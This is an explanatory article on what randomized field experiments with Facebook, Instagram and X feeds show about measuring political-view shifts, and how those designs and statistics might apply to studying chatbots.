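# What field experiments on social media feeds can teach about measuring whether chatbots shift political views

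## What does it mean to measure a shift in political views?

Social media platforms choose much of the political material that their users see, and chatbots now answer political questions for many of the same people. Researchers have studied whether either one changes people's political views. For social media, their main tool since 2020 has been the randomized experiment, in which they change what some users see, leave other users alone, and question both groups some weeks later. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments of this kind on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election campaign. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports one on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. Research on chatbots is newer, and in most of it participants hold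 a conversation that the researchers have set up. Far fewer studies follow people's everyday use of deployed chatbots, meaning those available to the public, such as ChatGPT.

### How a feed chooses posts, and how a chatbot differs

A feed is the stream of posts that appears when someone opens Facebook, Instagram or X, and feed ranking is the automatic selection and ordering of those posts. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), written by three managers at Facebook, describes that company's system. The system first gathers the posts that a user's friends, groups and followed pages have made since the last login, plus some older ones the user never saw, usually more than a thousand in total. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Heavier models then estimate how likely the user is to like or comment on each post, and a formula combines the estimates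 into one score, with weights that depend partly on surveys asking users which posts were worth their time. The system sorts the posts by score, then breaks up runs of the same kind of content, such as several videos in a row. The whole process takes about as long as the app takes to load.

Almost every platform ranks posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as likes, comments and watch time, as Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. A feed ordered by these predictions is an algorithmic feed. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The details of algorithmic feeds vary by platform and change often. The code that X published in January 2026, for example, mixes posts from followed accounts with posts that machine learning finds elsewhere on the platform, according to PPC Land's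 *X's algorithm source code drops*.

A chatbot writes a private reply to whatever the user has typed, rather than ranking a pool of existing posts as a feed does. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, contrasts search engines, which offer a list of sources, with chatbots, which give a single fluent answer. But chatbots resemble search more than feeds in how much control the user has. Narayanan notes that a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, while the search term tightly constrains search results. A chatbot user likewise picks the topic, and someone who never brings up politics may never get any. This makes it hard for researchers to set the "dose" of politics, and also hard to describe it afterwards, since no two users read the same text.

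### What counts as a political view

Studies measure several different things under this name, and they need not move together.

Issue opinions are the simplest to measure. People rate how far they agree with a policy or claim on a numbered scale. Policy priorities are the problems people think matter most. Gauthier and colleagues asked X users to rank policy areas, and treated inflation, immigration and crime as the issues that Republicans consider important. Someone can move inflation to the top of that list without changing their mind about how to deal with it. Candidate preference can be measured as a vote choice or a rating. In a US chatbot study covered in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, participants rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100 before talking to a chatbot for about six minutes.

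Party identification, the party a person claims as their own, is probably the hardest of these to change. Gauthier and colleagues added policy priorities and views of current events to their survey because they thought these might be less rigid than partisanship. A survey limited to party identification could miss changes in other views. But with dozens of questions, a few will show a difference by chance, so researchers often combine related answers into a single index and test that.

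Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other party. Researchers usually measure it with the feeling thermometer from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. In the wording reproduced in Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), respondents rate each party from 0 to 100, where ratings above 50 mean warm and favorable feelings, ratings below 50 mean unfavorable ones, and 50 means neither. A person who gives their own party 72 and the other party 26 has a score of 72 − 26 = 46. In interviews, Americans' average rating of the opposite party was 48 in 1978, 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. The rating fell by an average of roughly half a point a year from 1978 to 2024, which gives some sense of scale for an experiment that lasts weeks.

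The thermometer has quirks that matter when comparing studies. If the score above drops from 46 to 44, the person may have warmed to the other party or cooled towards their own, and the score doesn't show which. People who fill in the survey by themselves rate the other party 6 to 8 points lower than people who talk to an interviewer. Good Authority also cautions that a low rating does not amount to hatred, and that respondents asked about a "party" may be thinking of its leaders and activists. Some experiments ask about ordinary supporters instead. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), for example, Piccardi and colleagues reordered posts on X and asked participants how warm they felt towards people of the opposing party.

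Issue polarization is the distance between the policy positions of opposing political groups. *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale* points out that it can stay flat while affective polarization rises, since groups may come to dislike and distrust each other more even if their positions stay the same or become more moderate. Issue polarization also differs from a change in average opinion. Suppose Democrats average 70 on some policy and Republicans 30, with equal numbers of each. If a chatbot moves everyone up by 5 points, average opinion shifts but the distance is still 40. If it moves Democrats to 75 and Republicans to 25, the distance grows to 50 but the overall average stays the same. A study that reports only the average would show no change in the second case. Some definitions require more than distance. *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault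 Lines*, for example, describes issue-driven polarization as support that clusters around two distinct positions.

A five-point shift on a scale of political views could result from persuasion or manipulation, and the number doesn't show which. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them.

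### Why users and non-users make a bad comparison

Comparing people who use a feed or a chatbot with people who don't is a poor way to measure its effect on their views, because the two groups differed beforehand. In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and 24% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were using the chronological one when they joined. These people were a little older than the rest (an average of 51.6 years against 50.1), more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). If the two groups had also held different views, comparing them would not have shown how much of that difference came from the feed.

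People's political views can also affect what they read. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, observe that people with extreme views are more likely to consume like-minded content, so a correlation between the two may be spurious. A correlation between chatbot use and political views could mislead in the same way. In the AI Security Institute's survey, the equivalent of 13% of eligible UK voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in 2024, and there is little reason to expect those people to match everyone else in age or interest in politics.

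Random assignment deals with differences between groups that nobody has measured, which statistical adjustment can't do. Researchers choose at random who gets the altered feed, and in a large sample this spreads age, temperament and prior opinion about evenly over both groups. If the groups' views later differ by too much to be luck, the difference comes from the altered feed.

Random assignment can still leave small imbalances between groups. In the X experiment, 77% of participants assigned to the algorithmic feed had already been using it, against 75% of those assigned to the chronological feed, and the analysis corrects for this difference. Dropouts are a more serious concern because people choose to leave. Participants who had to switch feeds quit slightly more often than those who did not (22.7% against 20.9%), so Gauthier and colleagues checked whether departures could explain their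 results and concluded that they could not. Random assignment also does not make volunteers typical of all users.

### Reading a result: an invented example

Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 regular users of a chatbot and randomly assign half of them to a setting that makes it mention the case for a higher minimum wage whenever wages come up. The other half keep the ordinary version. Eight weeks later, everyone rates their support for a higher minimum wage from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). The group with the setting averages 52, and the other group averages 50.

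But 200 of the 1,000 people with the setting turned it off in the first week. Compliance, the share of people who stick to what the researchers assigned, was 80% in that group. Researchers usually keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. Dropping the 200 would bring back the problem of people choosing their own group, since those who turned the setting off may well be the ones who dislike minimum wages. The difference of 52 − 50 = 2 points is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between people assigned to a treatment and people not assigned to it, whether or not they complied.

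If the setting had no effect on those who turned it off, all of the movement came from the other 800, and the average effect on them was 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 points. If only 20% had complied, the same 2.5-point effect on compliers would have produced an intention-to-treat effect of half a point. Noncompliance diluted the effect little in the X experiment, where about 85% of participants reported sticking to their feed. Among those who let a browser extension check, the figure was 89%.

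A 2-point shift on a 100-point scale can't be compared directly with a shift on a seven-point scale, so researchers convert both into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary within a group. If ratings in the example have an SD of 25 points, the effect is 2 / 25 = 0.08 SD. Researchers can also use SDs for quantities other than opinions. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, reduced the share of posts that came from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% and report this as 0.77 SD. However, an effect can be larger in SDs because the sample is more uniform, even if the treatment is no stronger. In a group whose ratings had an SD of only 10 points, the same 2-point effect would be 0.2 SD.

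Another 2,000 people would not produce a difference of exactly 2 again. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true effect in 95 of 100 repetitions. Here the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

25 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 1.1 points,

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about −0.2 to 4.2. Zero lies inside it, so the researchers would report no statistically significant effect. With 8,000 participants the same 2 points would have an interval from 0.9 to 3.1, and would count as significant. Asking the question before the eight weeks as well as after also narrows the interval, because the analysis can then remove much of the variation that people brought with them.

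"No significant effect" can therefore mean very different things. The smaller study's results are compatible with both no effect and a shift of 4 points. Its minimum detectable effect, the smallest shift it could reliably detect, matters as much as what it found.

### Survey experiments and field experiments

The names "survey experiment" and "field experiment" are a little misleading, because both kinds of study randomize and both usually measure opinions with survey questions. They differ in how people encounter the treatment. In a survey experiment, researchers assign paid participants a message or a conversation and question them about it, usually in one sitting. In a field experiment, people use a product as they normally would while researchers vary something in it. Nyhan and colleagues altered the Facebook feeds of consenting users for three months in 2020, and invited participants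 to five surveys before and after the election. They criticized earlier experiments on echo chambers because most were brief and used simulated content, which made it hard to know whether the findings held in real life.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller: to be persuaded, a person must first receive a message and then accept it. A survey experiment more or less guarantees that participants receive the message, so it measures whether they accept it. That makes it a good test of whether a chatbot's arguments convince people who hear them, but a poor guide to how many voters would hear them.

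The gap between effects in a survey and effects in everyday use can be large. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up (stealth persuasion). Over eight weeks, this moved attitudes by 0.034 SD. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued its case (overt persuasion) moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. The survey setting may not explain the whole difference, because the treatments also differed in how openly the chatbot argued and how much argument people encountered. Still, 0.36 SD would probably be far off as a forecast of the effect of everyday use.

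The best-known feed experiments took place in the field, and most chatbot experiments have not, which is why it matters which parts of the feed research apply to deployed chatbots. The designs might, if researchers can vary a chatbot the way they vary a feed. Effect sizes look harder to apply, because a feed shows people political content they did not ask for, while a chatbot mostly answers questions. Null results are even harder to apply. When Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months, neither issue polarization nor affective polarization changed significantly. Whether chatbots would also have no significant effect depends on why changing the feed had none.

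## What did the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram feeds find?

The 2020 experiments were part of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, in which university researchers worked with Meta, the company that owns both platforms. Around the presidential election, the team gave some users a chronological feed, hid reshared posts from others, and showed a third group fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Later papers cover the removal of political advertisements and the removal of posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. All five interventions changed what people saw, but none had a detectable effect on polarization.

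According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 other researchers. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. They registered their analysis plans before the data were available, so they could not choose their main tests after seeing the results.

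### Who took part

Meta placed survey invitations at the top of users' feeds in August and September 2020. About 14.6 million Facebook users saw one, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of several groups with altered feeds. Participants did not know which group they were in.

The three changes to ordinary posts ran from 24 September to 23 December, spanning the election on 3 November. In the like-minded-source experiment, two of the five surveys came before the change began and three came while it was running. The attitude results come from the surveys after the election, when the feeds were still altered, so they can't show whether an effect would have lasted once the feeds went back to normal.

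The volunteers differed from typical Facebook users. In that experiment, Nyhan and colleagues report, 51% had a college degree and 54% were Democrats or leaned that way. According to Iyer, the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average for people in the US who use it at least monthly. To correct for such differences, the researchers gave more weight to survey answers from the kinds of people who seldom volunteered. The weighted results estimate the effect on all eligible users, while the unweighted results estimate the effect on the participants. The two were usually close, but they led to different conclusions about news knowledge.

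### How much the feeds changed

Participants whose feeds had reshares removed saw no posts that a friend, group or page had passed on from somewhere else. This was a substantial change, since reshared posts are an estimated 25% of what people see on Facebook, according to R Street, a US think tank.

To reduce content from like-minded sources, the researchers used an internal Facebook model that scored each user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). A page or group's score was the average for its audience. Friends, pages and groups counted as liberal at 0.4 or below and conservative at 0.6 or above. For a participant who leaned conservative, the system pushed down all content from conservative friends, pages and groups, political or not, as far as it could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty. Nyhan and colleagues included nonpolitical posts because politics takes up little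 of the average feed, and because posts about other things can carry political cues.

The table compares the three changes on Facebook, with percentages from Iyer and Nyhan and colleagues. "Cross-cutting" sources lean the opposite way from the user.

| | Control group | Chronological feed | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
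| Share of posts from cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Political content | – | more | less political news | slightly less |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | – | up by more than two-thirds | less | down by about a quarter |
| Time spent on Facebook | – | substantially less | about 5% less | no significant change |

People given the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. They also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. They used the platforms much less, with fewer likes and comments, and over the whole study spent 2.19 extra hours on TikTok and 5.63 on YouTube. This complicates the experiment as a test of ranking, because the group spent less time on the platforms as well as seeing a different feed.

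Without reshares, people saw more posts from groups and pages and fewer from friends, whose share of the feed fell by 10 percentage points. They also clicked on partisan news less often. But they did not move to other platforms in significant numbers.

Showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources did not produce a matching rise in posts from opposing ones. The average participant in the control group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources, compared with 255 and 92 in the altered group. Sources that lean neither way filled more of the freed space than opposing sources did, rising from 25.6% to 35.9% of the feed. Nyhan and colleagues had expected something like this, since a feed draws mostly on accounts that people already follow, and few of those lean the other way. Participants also compensated a little by commenting on or resharing the like-minded posts they still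 saw at a rate 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group's.

The experiments changed a large share of users' feeds, but a much smaller amount of political content. For the median US Facebook user, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed and news 6.7%. At that rate, a feed of 267 posts a day would contain about 18 political ones.

### What happened to people's views

Guess and colleagues predicted that a chronological feed would reduce issue polarization, affective polarization, knowledge about the campaign, and political participation. They found no significant change in either kind of polarization or in political knowledge, and turnout did not differ between the groups.

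Removing reshares had about as little effect on attitudes. People who saw less inflammatory content did not become less polarized, contrary to the prediction. Iyer lists other outcomes that did not change: how accurate people thought various factual claims were, trust in the media, confidence in political institutions, belief that the election was legitimate, and support for political violence.

The like-minded experiment has the most detailed published numbers. It had 23,377 participants who completed at least one survey after the election, out of 28,296 who were eligible, and eight main attitude outcomes:

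- affective polarization
- ideological extremity
- ideologically consistent issue positions
- ideologically consistent evaluations of social groups
- ideologically consistent vote choice and candidate evaluations
- beliefs about election misconduct and outcomes that suit one's party
- views of the electoral system that suit one's party
- views on respect for election norms that suit one's party

Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. Nyhan and colleagues calculated that, for these seven, they could have missed an effect of at most 0.1 SD in either direction. The remaining estimate, for vote choice and candidate evaluations, was 0.056 SD, with a range from 0.001 to 0.111. People who saw fewer like-minded posts were slightly more consistent in their political choices, the opposite of what the echo-chamber theory predicts. This result was not significant after the researchers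 corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, and I would not rely on it.

The estimates are more precise for the people who took part than for Facebook users as a whole. Within the sample, the minimum detectable effect for affective polarization was 0.019 SD. The bounds for all users are wider, at 0.1 SD, probably because weighting adds noise by giving a few people a lot of weight. On the strictest reading, the experiment rules out an effect on the average user that is larger than small, but it can't rule out a very small one.

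An average near zero could also result from opposite effects in different groups. Nyhan and colleagues checked whether effects varied with political ideology, political sophistication, digital literacy, or how much political or like-minded content people had seen beforehand. None of their 272 subgroup estimates for the main outcomes was significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. Age and years on Facebook made no apparent difference either.

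The clearest exception to the pattern was news knowledge. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), which Guess also led, reports that participants without reshares had clearly lower news knowledge. The estimate weighted to represent all users was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so it is uncertain how far the loss would extend beyond the volunteers. The effect is plausible, though, because reshares carried much of the political news in people's feeds, and the researchers had predicted that removing them would reduce knowledge. A companion experiment that paid people to leave Facebook for six weeks also lowered news knowledge, by about 0.1 standard deviations, without significantly changing polarization.

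### Removing advertisements and untrustworthy sources

Political ads are a more direct test of persuasion, since some of them are meant to change votes. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) replaced them with non-political ads for the six weeks before the election. Of the 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users who began the experiment, 27,608 and 19,483 completed the final survey. A second Facebook group lost only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters.

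People in the Facebook control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week, but the median was 9 because a small number of users saw a great many. Effects on knowledge, affective polarization, issue polarization, perceived legitimacy of the election and political participation were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude effects above 0.043 SD. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the US has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so the interval excludes an effect larger than about two years of that trend.

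In one result that went against the pattern, participants who lost only the targeted ads voted for Trump slightly more, by 0.027 on a scale from −1 (a Biden vote) to 1 (a Trump vote). The p-value was 0.007 before adjustment for multiple tests and 0.158 after it. Allcott and colleagues think, with good reason, that this was a fluke, because removing all political ads had no such effect and the shift seemed to come from people who would have seen few ads anyway.

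The ads may have had little chance of persuading people. Campaigns showed them mostly to their own supporters, and 46% of the presidential ads that participants saw asked for donations, while 26% tried to persuade. Despite the null result, the ads may have been worth buying, because an effect too small to detect among tens of thousands of people can still matter to a campaign that reaches millions. The data are compatible with as many as 30 net votes per $1,000 of advertising, while an earlier estimate for television is about six.

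The newest experiment removed posts from sources that Meta's fact-checking partners had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut exposure to these sources by about 70% on both platforms but had no measurable effects, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content. The experiment had nearly 16,000 participants and measured ten outcomes on each platform, including polarization and belief in false claims, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). But the change removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day, according to Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, the misinformation researcher who wrote the UTS article. The heaviest consumers had more posts removed, but the estimates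 for them are less precise.

### What the researchers claimed

Guess and colleagues concluded that social media algorithms "may not be the root cause" of phenomena such as rising polarization, but they acknowledged several limitations. Three months may be too short for a feed to change anyone's politics, and the result may not carry over to countries other than the US. Participants with a chronological feed also still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic, and those feeds may have shaped what the friends chose to post. An experiment on individuals therefore can't show what would happen if a whole country switched to chronological feeds.

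Nyhan and colleagues also cautioned that their design could not capture the effects of earlier Facebook use or effects that build up over years. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content and did not test increasing it, which might polarize people even if reducing it does not make them less polarized. They listed this as one of three possible explanations for the null results. The other two, which are also plausible, are that Facebook is a small part of most people's information and that persuasion is hard, perhaps especially during a bitter presidential election.

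Meta drew a broader conclusion than the experiments support. Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds* quotes Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, as saying the findings fitted a growing body of research with "little evidence" that social media drives people apart or does much to change their politics. The experiments compared versions of a feed among adults, most of whom had used social media for years, and such a comparison cannot measure effects that both versions share.

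### Did Meta's emergency changes spoil the comparison?

The most serious objection to the chronological-feed experiment is that its control group had a different algorithm in November than in October. From around the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithmic feed to make untrustworthy news about the election less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes overlapped with the experiment and that the original paper did not report them. Readers could easily conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation, when the experiment had partly tested an emergency version.

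To estimate the size of the problem, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that counts how often users viewed links to news sites. They classified the sites using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for accuracy. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sites' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year around the experiment. In the experiment, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The emergency changes could account for a considerable part of that gap.

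As a rough calculation, suppose the chronological feed contained 100 units of untrustworthy content and the algorithmic feed contained 59. If the emergency changes had cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the experiment, that feed would otherwise have contained 59 / 0.76 ≈ 78 units, still 22% less than the chronological feed. This correction is probably too large because the changes covered only about half of the experiment. But the changes may also have cut more than 24%, because election misinformation may have surged at the same time, as Bagchi and colleagues note. To account for the whole gap between the feeds, the cut would have had to be at least about 41% throughout the experiment.

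It is also uncertain when the control condition began to change. Another paper from the Meta project tracked how posts spread across Facebook and found that views of the most widely shared misinformation fell to nearly zero in the two weeks before the election. Iyer reports that its researchers connected this drop to the emergency measures. If they are right, the change began in October.

The project's members have a partial answer, because the original paper warned that results might differ under another ranking system, as Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge. That warning covers the general point, but readers could not have learned from it that the ranking system changed during the study. A later exchange concerned the project's independence. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the project's academics, rejected a description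 of the research as giving industry partners control over how variables were coded. Their critics responded in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures. The critics have the better case on disclosure. Who controlled the coding is a separate question, and answering it would not show how the feed worked in November.

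The objection weakens the findings on attitudes much less. Random assignment still worked, so the groups give a fair comparison between a chronological feed and whatever algorithm Facebook was running at the time. In the like-minded experiment, the control group's share of like-minded posts stayed stable throughout the three months, so the intended contrast between the groups remained. The control group's figures are also identical across the three experiments in the table, which suggests that they shared one control group. If so, anything odd about that group affects all three null results, and together they provide less evidence than three independent experiments would.

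If the emergency changes worked only by removing untrustworthy content, they seem unlikely to have calmed the control group enough to hide a polarizing effect of the normal algorithm. The experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed about three untrustworthy posts a day, or 70% of those that remained, with no measurable effect. The 24% estimate implies that the emergency changes removed one or two a day. This comparison is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently.

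The 63 changes may also have altered the feed in ways neither study measured, and the public does not know the exact timing or effects of most of them. The null result therefore applies to the feeds people had in late 2020 and is weaker evidence about the algorithm Facebook ran in ordinary months.

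## Why did experiments on X find effects?

The Meta experiments took an algorithmic feed away from people already used to one. About a quarter of the X users Gauthier and colleagues recruited in 2023 had chosen the chronological feed, so the researchers could also test switching the algorithm on. Switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no comparable effect, and neither change affected partisanship or affective polarization. In 2024 another team did shift affective polarization on X by moving only hostile political posts up or down the feed.

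### Switching the algorithm on and off

X offered the two feeds as tabs. "Following" was chronological, while "For you" added posts from accounts the user didn't follow and reordered the whole feed. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Without X's involvement, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one tab for about seven weeks between July and September. Participants earned $2.50 for using that tab and returning for the final survey.

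The experiment assigned people to a feed regardless of which one they had been using, so some had to switch and others did not. The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on comes from comparing people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed with people who stayed on the chronological feed. Only 1,206 of the 4,965 participants who finished had started on the chronological feed, so this estimate is based on two groups of 626 and 580 people.

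The table shows the estimated effects in standard deviations. In the first four rows, a positive number means a move towards the conservative or pro-Kremlin position.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes on policy and current news | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
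| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | 0.002 |
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |

The estimated effects of switching the algorithm on are all statistically significant except the one for partisanship and affective polarization. None of the estimated effects of switching it off is significant. For the index of all policy and news attitudes, the 95% confidence interval for switching the algorithm on runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

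A small sample can't explain why switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect. The published p-value for the attitude index implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, which excludes the −0.12 SD expected if switching off had fully reversed the effect of switching on.

The switch-on estimate is much less precise. Gauthier and colleagues recruited as many people as their budget allowed, without calculating in advance how many they needed. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.043 SD. By the usual rule, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2.8 standard errors, here 0.12 SD, which is almost exactly what they found. An experiment with this precision would often miss a smaller effect and would tend to overestimate one it did detect, so the true shift could well be smaller than 0.12 SD.

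The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small to test this difference reliably. If the difference is real, the algorithm widened the gap between the parties on these issues without making people like the other party less.

Judith Möller, a communication researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, described the effects as small. In her view, media typically change which issues people find important more easily than which party they identify with. But the effects on views of the war in Ukraine are more unusual, and she knew of few earlier studies that had found this kind of conservative shift from social media.

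### How a follow can outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts that people follow. Their explanation has several steps, and they collected some data on each.

The explanation begins with which posts the algorithm promoted. Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in both the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, which is unsurprising in a sample with twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The mix of people and organizations posting changed more. News outlets supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological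 feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

Some users then followed accounts like those the algorithm had shown them. Among people who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The group that switched also followed more political activists, and conservative activists accounted for the whole increase. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many liberal accounts or news outlets they followed. This evidence comes from only 556 people, because fewer than half of the participants shared their account names.

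After people switch from the algorithm to a chronological feed, they still see posts from accounts they followed while using the algorithm, because a chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts. The researchers could check this because the extension had saved both feeds, whichever one a person was using. The chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. The feeds saved before the experiment showed no such difference.

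If one of these people now went back to the chronological tab, they would stop seeing posts the algorithm had brought in from strangers, but they would still see posts from every activist they had followed in the meantime. According to Gauthier and colleagues, most long-standing users of the algorithmic feed were already in this position when the experiment switched it off. These users didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, and their political views stayed the same.

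The explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested only part of it. No participant had the feed algorithm switched on and then off again, so the claim that the effect lasts comes from comparing different people. The experiment did not randomize whom people followed, so they may have changed their minds first and followed conservative activists as a result. An opinion can also outlast the posts that produced it, even if the person follows nobody new.

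New political content does not always change what people go on to see. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment on YouTube during the 2024 US elections, participants watched around 70 videos by progressive-minded creators, but the political slant of their wider viewing history did not change significantly. The median participant watched almost 1,000 videos during that time, so the added videos were a small part of the total.

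Experiments that paid people to leave a platform altogether offer another check, because leaving also removes the posts from followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues point out that quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. The companion experiment to Meta's in 2020 found no significant change in polarization. It reduced net votes for Trump, but not by enough to pass the threshold its researchers had set in advance, so this is weak support at best.

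### What outside experts doubted

People who use a chronological feed on X have chosen it, since the algorithmic feed is the default. They may differ from other users in ways that affect how they respond to political posts. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on characteristics such as age, race and education, and the asymmetry remained. They could not match the groups on traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raised the same concern in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). This is probably the most important reservation, because the effect of switching the algorithm on could be measured only among people who had avoided it, and may not apply to the three-quarters who had not.

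Other experts in the same collection were cautious about generalizing the result. Ramón Salaverría, a journalism researcher, warned against assuming that every platform influences its users as X did, and noted that a seven-week experiment can't show the effects of years of exposure. Celia Díaz Catalán, a political scientist, observed that the participants were already frequent X users, so the experiment doesn't show how the algorithm would affect new users. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, thinks the algorithm amplified whatever was most engaging, which in the US in 2023 happened to be conservative content. In another country or year, the same mechanism could shift people's views in the other direction.

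Participants also knew which feed they were using, whereas those in the Meta experiments did not know their group. Möller accepts that people may behave differently when they know they are being studied, but argues that this should matter little because the comparison group knew it too. She was more struck by the higher dropout among people who had to switch feeds, which suggested to her that switching was technically difficult or inconvenient.

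### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between feeds changes thousands of posts at once, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved only one kind of post and left the rest of the feed as X had ordered it. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

The researchers used a browser extension to reorder participants' feeds without X's cooperation. Whenever a participant opened the "For you" tab, the extension intercepted the batch of about 35 posts from X and passed it to the researchers' server. A classifier picked out the political posts, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model checked each one for eight features, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and a biased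 reading of politicized facts. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. The server reordered the batch and sent it back, which added about three seconds the first time the feed opened.

The team recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 of them completed one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. One experiment moved hostile posts down the feed (727 people), and the other added hostile posts from the participant's own political side (529 people). The treatment groups saw an ordinary feed for three days, then an altered one for seven. The next day, all participants rated people of the opposing party on the feeling thermometer.

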